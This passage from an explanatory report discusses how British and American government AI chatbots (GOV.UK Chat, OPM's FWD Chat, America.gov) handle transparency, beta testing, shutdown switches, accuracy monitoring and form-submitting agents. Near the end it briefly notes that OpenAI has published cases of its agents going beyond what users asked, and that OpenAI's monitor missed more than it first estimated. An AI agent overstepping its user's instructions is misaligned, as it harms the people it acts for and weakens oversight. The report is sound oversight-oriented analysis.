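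Britain has only part of this. GDS logs access to the system staff use to manage GOV.UK Chat, and anyone can follow changes to most of the code. But GDS keeps the prompts in a private package, so outsiders cannot see when they change. If a minister asked GDS to stop the chatbot from discussing a failed policy, and GDS agreed, there might be no public record of it. Officials would have grounds to refuse, because the Civil Service Code requires them to be impartial. They could also cite GDS's rule against fixes for particular questions, although GDS adopted it for technical reasons.

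GDS could publish a summary of each important change without revealing the prompts. For example, a notice that "from today the tool declines questions about past elections" would let the public see the decision and argue about it, and would give an attacker almost no help.

### A beta that people can try to break

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) also opened its tool to everyone, but it was more cautious than the team behind America.gov. On 7 October 2026 it released FWD Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about the federal workforce, as a beta (test) version. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, invited people to "try to break it" and send feedback. People outside the agency had already tested it. One of them, the data scientist Abigail Haddad, repeated an earlier question after the release and got a better answer, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot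 for federal workforce data* (2026).

FWD Chat uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to translate each question into SQL, a language for searching databases, and then runs the query on OPM's data. Suppose a journalist asks how many people quit the civil service last year. In simplified form, the model might write:

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM separations WHERE year = 2025 AND reason = 'quit'

The database does the counting, so the model has less opportunity to invent a number. It can still misinterpret the question. If it left out the condition on the reason, the total would look just as precise but would include people who had retired or lost their jobs.

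Users can open a panel under each successful answer to see the exact query. This makes the answer easier to check than one from GOV.UK Chat, which links to its sources but does not show how the model interpreted them. The panel mostly helps people who can read SQL, but they can warn everyone else about errors. It does not help when the tool fails to answer. Bernhard Kluger, an OPM official under Obama, could not find out how many probationary employees the government had dismissed in 2025, a politically sensitive number. The data may not include that number, but without a query, a user cannot easily tell whether that is why the tool failed.

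OPM updates the tool twice a month and planned to collect feedback for a month before making improvements. Starr is particularly interested in the questions the tool could not answer. This approach works well when people can check and correct a tool's mistakes before anyone suffers much harm, but it would be a poor way to test a chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for a benefit, because the people who found the faults could lose money.

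OPM plans to connect FWD Chat to America.gov. People who ask questions there may not realise that the answers come from a test version, so OPM should show the warning and the query with each answer.

### When to switch a tool off

The Government Digital Service (GDS) can turn GOV.UK Chat off very quickly. *Turning GOV.UK Chat off*, which GDS last updated in February 2026, gives the steps. A member of staff with the right permissions opens a settings page, chooses the option and leaves a comment to record the reason. The app then gets a "service unavailable" response to every question. Staff can separately switch off the web version, which departments use for testing.

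The page gives no criteria for switching the chatbot off. GDS may have some in an internal document, but if it doesn't, a member of staff who finds a serious fault on a Saturday has to judge whether it is bad enough to take down a service that ministers have promoted. The switch also turns the chatbot off for every topic. If the chatbot were wrong only about heating payments, GDS might prefer a temporary guardrail that declines those questions and links to the relevant page.

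Vought's memorandum and GSA's own rules give American agencies written conditions for stopping a tool, but these are mostly about procedure. An agency could follow every required practice and still have a tool that gives a lot of wrong answers.

A team could decide in advance which results would trigger action. Suppose GDS had experts score a random 200 answers a week. If the true accuracy were 90%, the standard error would be √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. A weekly score below about 84% would be very unlikely to occur by chance, so GDS could commit to investigating any such score immediately and restricting the tool if it found no harmless explanation. If true accuracy fell to 85%, the weekly score would be below 84% only about 30% of the time, so GDS would typically need three or four weeks to notice. A larger weekly sample would let it notice sooner. Some faults,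 such as revealing personal data, should trigger action the first time they happen.

Even an immediate shutdown does not undo the answers people have already received. A correction in August does not help a pensioner who spent her heating payment in June. GDS could use its stored conversations to find and warn the people affected if it can link conversations to accounts, which may be feasible because the app requires people to sign in. GDS has not described a plan for such warnings, and it would have to tell users beforehand that it might contact them.

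### When tools act for people

A tool is harder to switch off once it can submit forms. The Government Digital Service (GDS) says it has been experimenting since March 2026 with an assistant that could complete tasks for people. The first pilot helped people aged 16 to 24 explore careers.

America.gov has a firmer timetable. Mary Bati, the National Design Studio's chief information officer, said that online passport applications would start to go live in December 2026 and that most Americans would be able to apply online by the end of 2027. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) reports that people will prove who they are through Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service. Gebbia has also promised that people who change their names after marriage will be able to submit the documents without leaving the site.

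At present a user can ignore a bad answer or check it against the official page. If a tool enters the wrong date of birth and submits the application, the mistake has already reached the State Department. The team therefore has to test what the tool does as well as what it writes. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If a tool gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the task correctly about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

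A final screen that shows the completed form would catch some mistakes, though people may skim it, as caseworkers may skim a summary. The tool should also record every action so that officials can reverse the wrong ones. An off switch that rejects every request, as GOV.UK Chat's does now, could leave people with half-finished applications, so they would need a way to save their work and continue elsewhere.

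Bati stressed that the studio, GSA and the White House "don't own" the services behind America.gov, and that the State Department will still decide who gets a passport. This keeps the chatbot out of the decision, but it does not settle who is responsible if the chatbot fills in a form badly. The State Department might blame the studio, and the studio might respond that it only provides access to the service. Before the first application, they need to agree on who is responsible for such errors and which of them can stop the tool.

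### What labs disclose after release

AI labs also release some models in stages, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. They do this mainly to limit misuse, so their staged releases reveal little about whether a pensioner will get a correct answer from a government tool. But labs have more experience than government teams with tools that take actions, and they have begun to publish what goes wrong.

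OpenAI has published cases of its own agents misbehaving. A government team that plans to let a chatbot submit forms can learn more from such cases than from an average success rate, because the cases show how a tool may go beyond what its user asked for. GDS and the National Design Studio do not appear to have published anything comparable about their chatbots since launch.

A lab's list of its failures is incomplete because the company chooses what to include and can report only what it notices. OpenAI's early estimate of how much its monitor missed looks much too low compared with outside testers' later estimate. A government team should therefore publish how many conversations it checked along with the faults it found, since a short list could mean either that the tool has few faults or that the team checked few conversations.

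The British transparency standard does not require incident reports, but GDS could start a public log of faults. An entry on the heating payment, for example, could give the date, the condition the answer left out, how many people received that answer, and whether the tool passed when GDS retested it.
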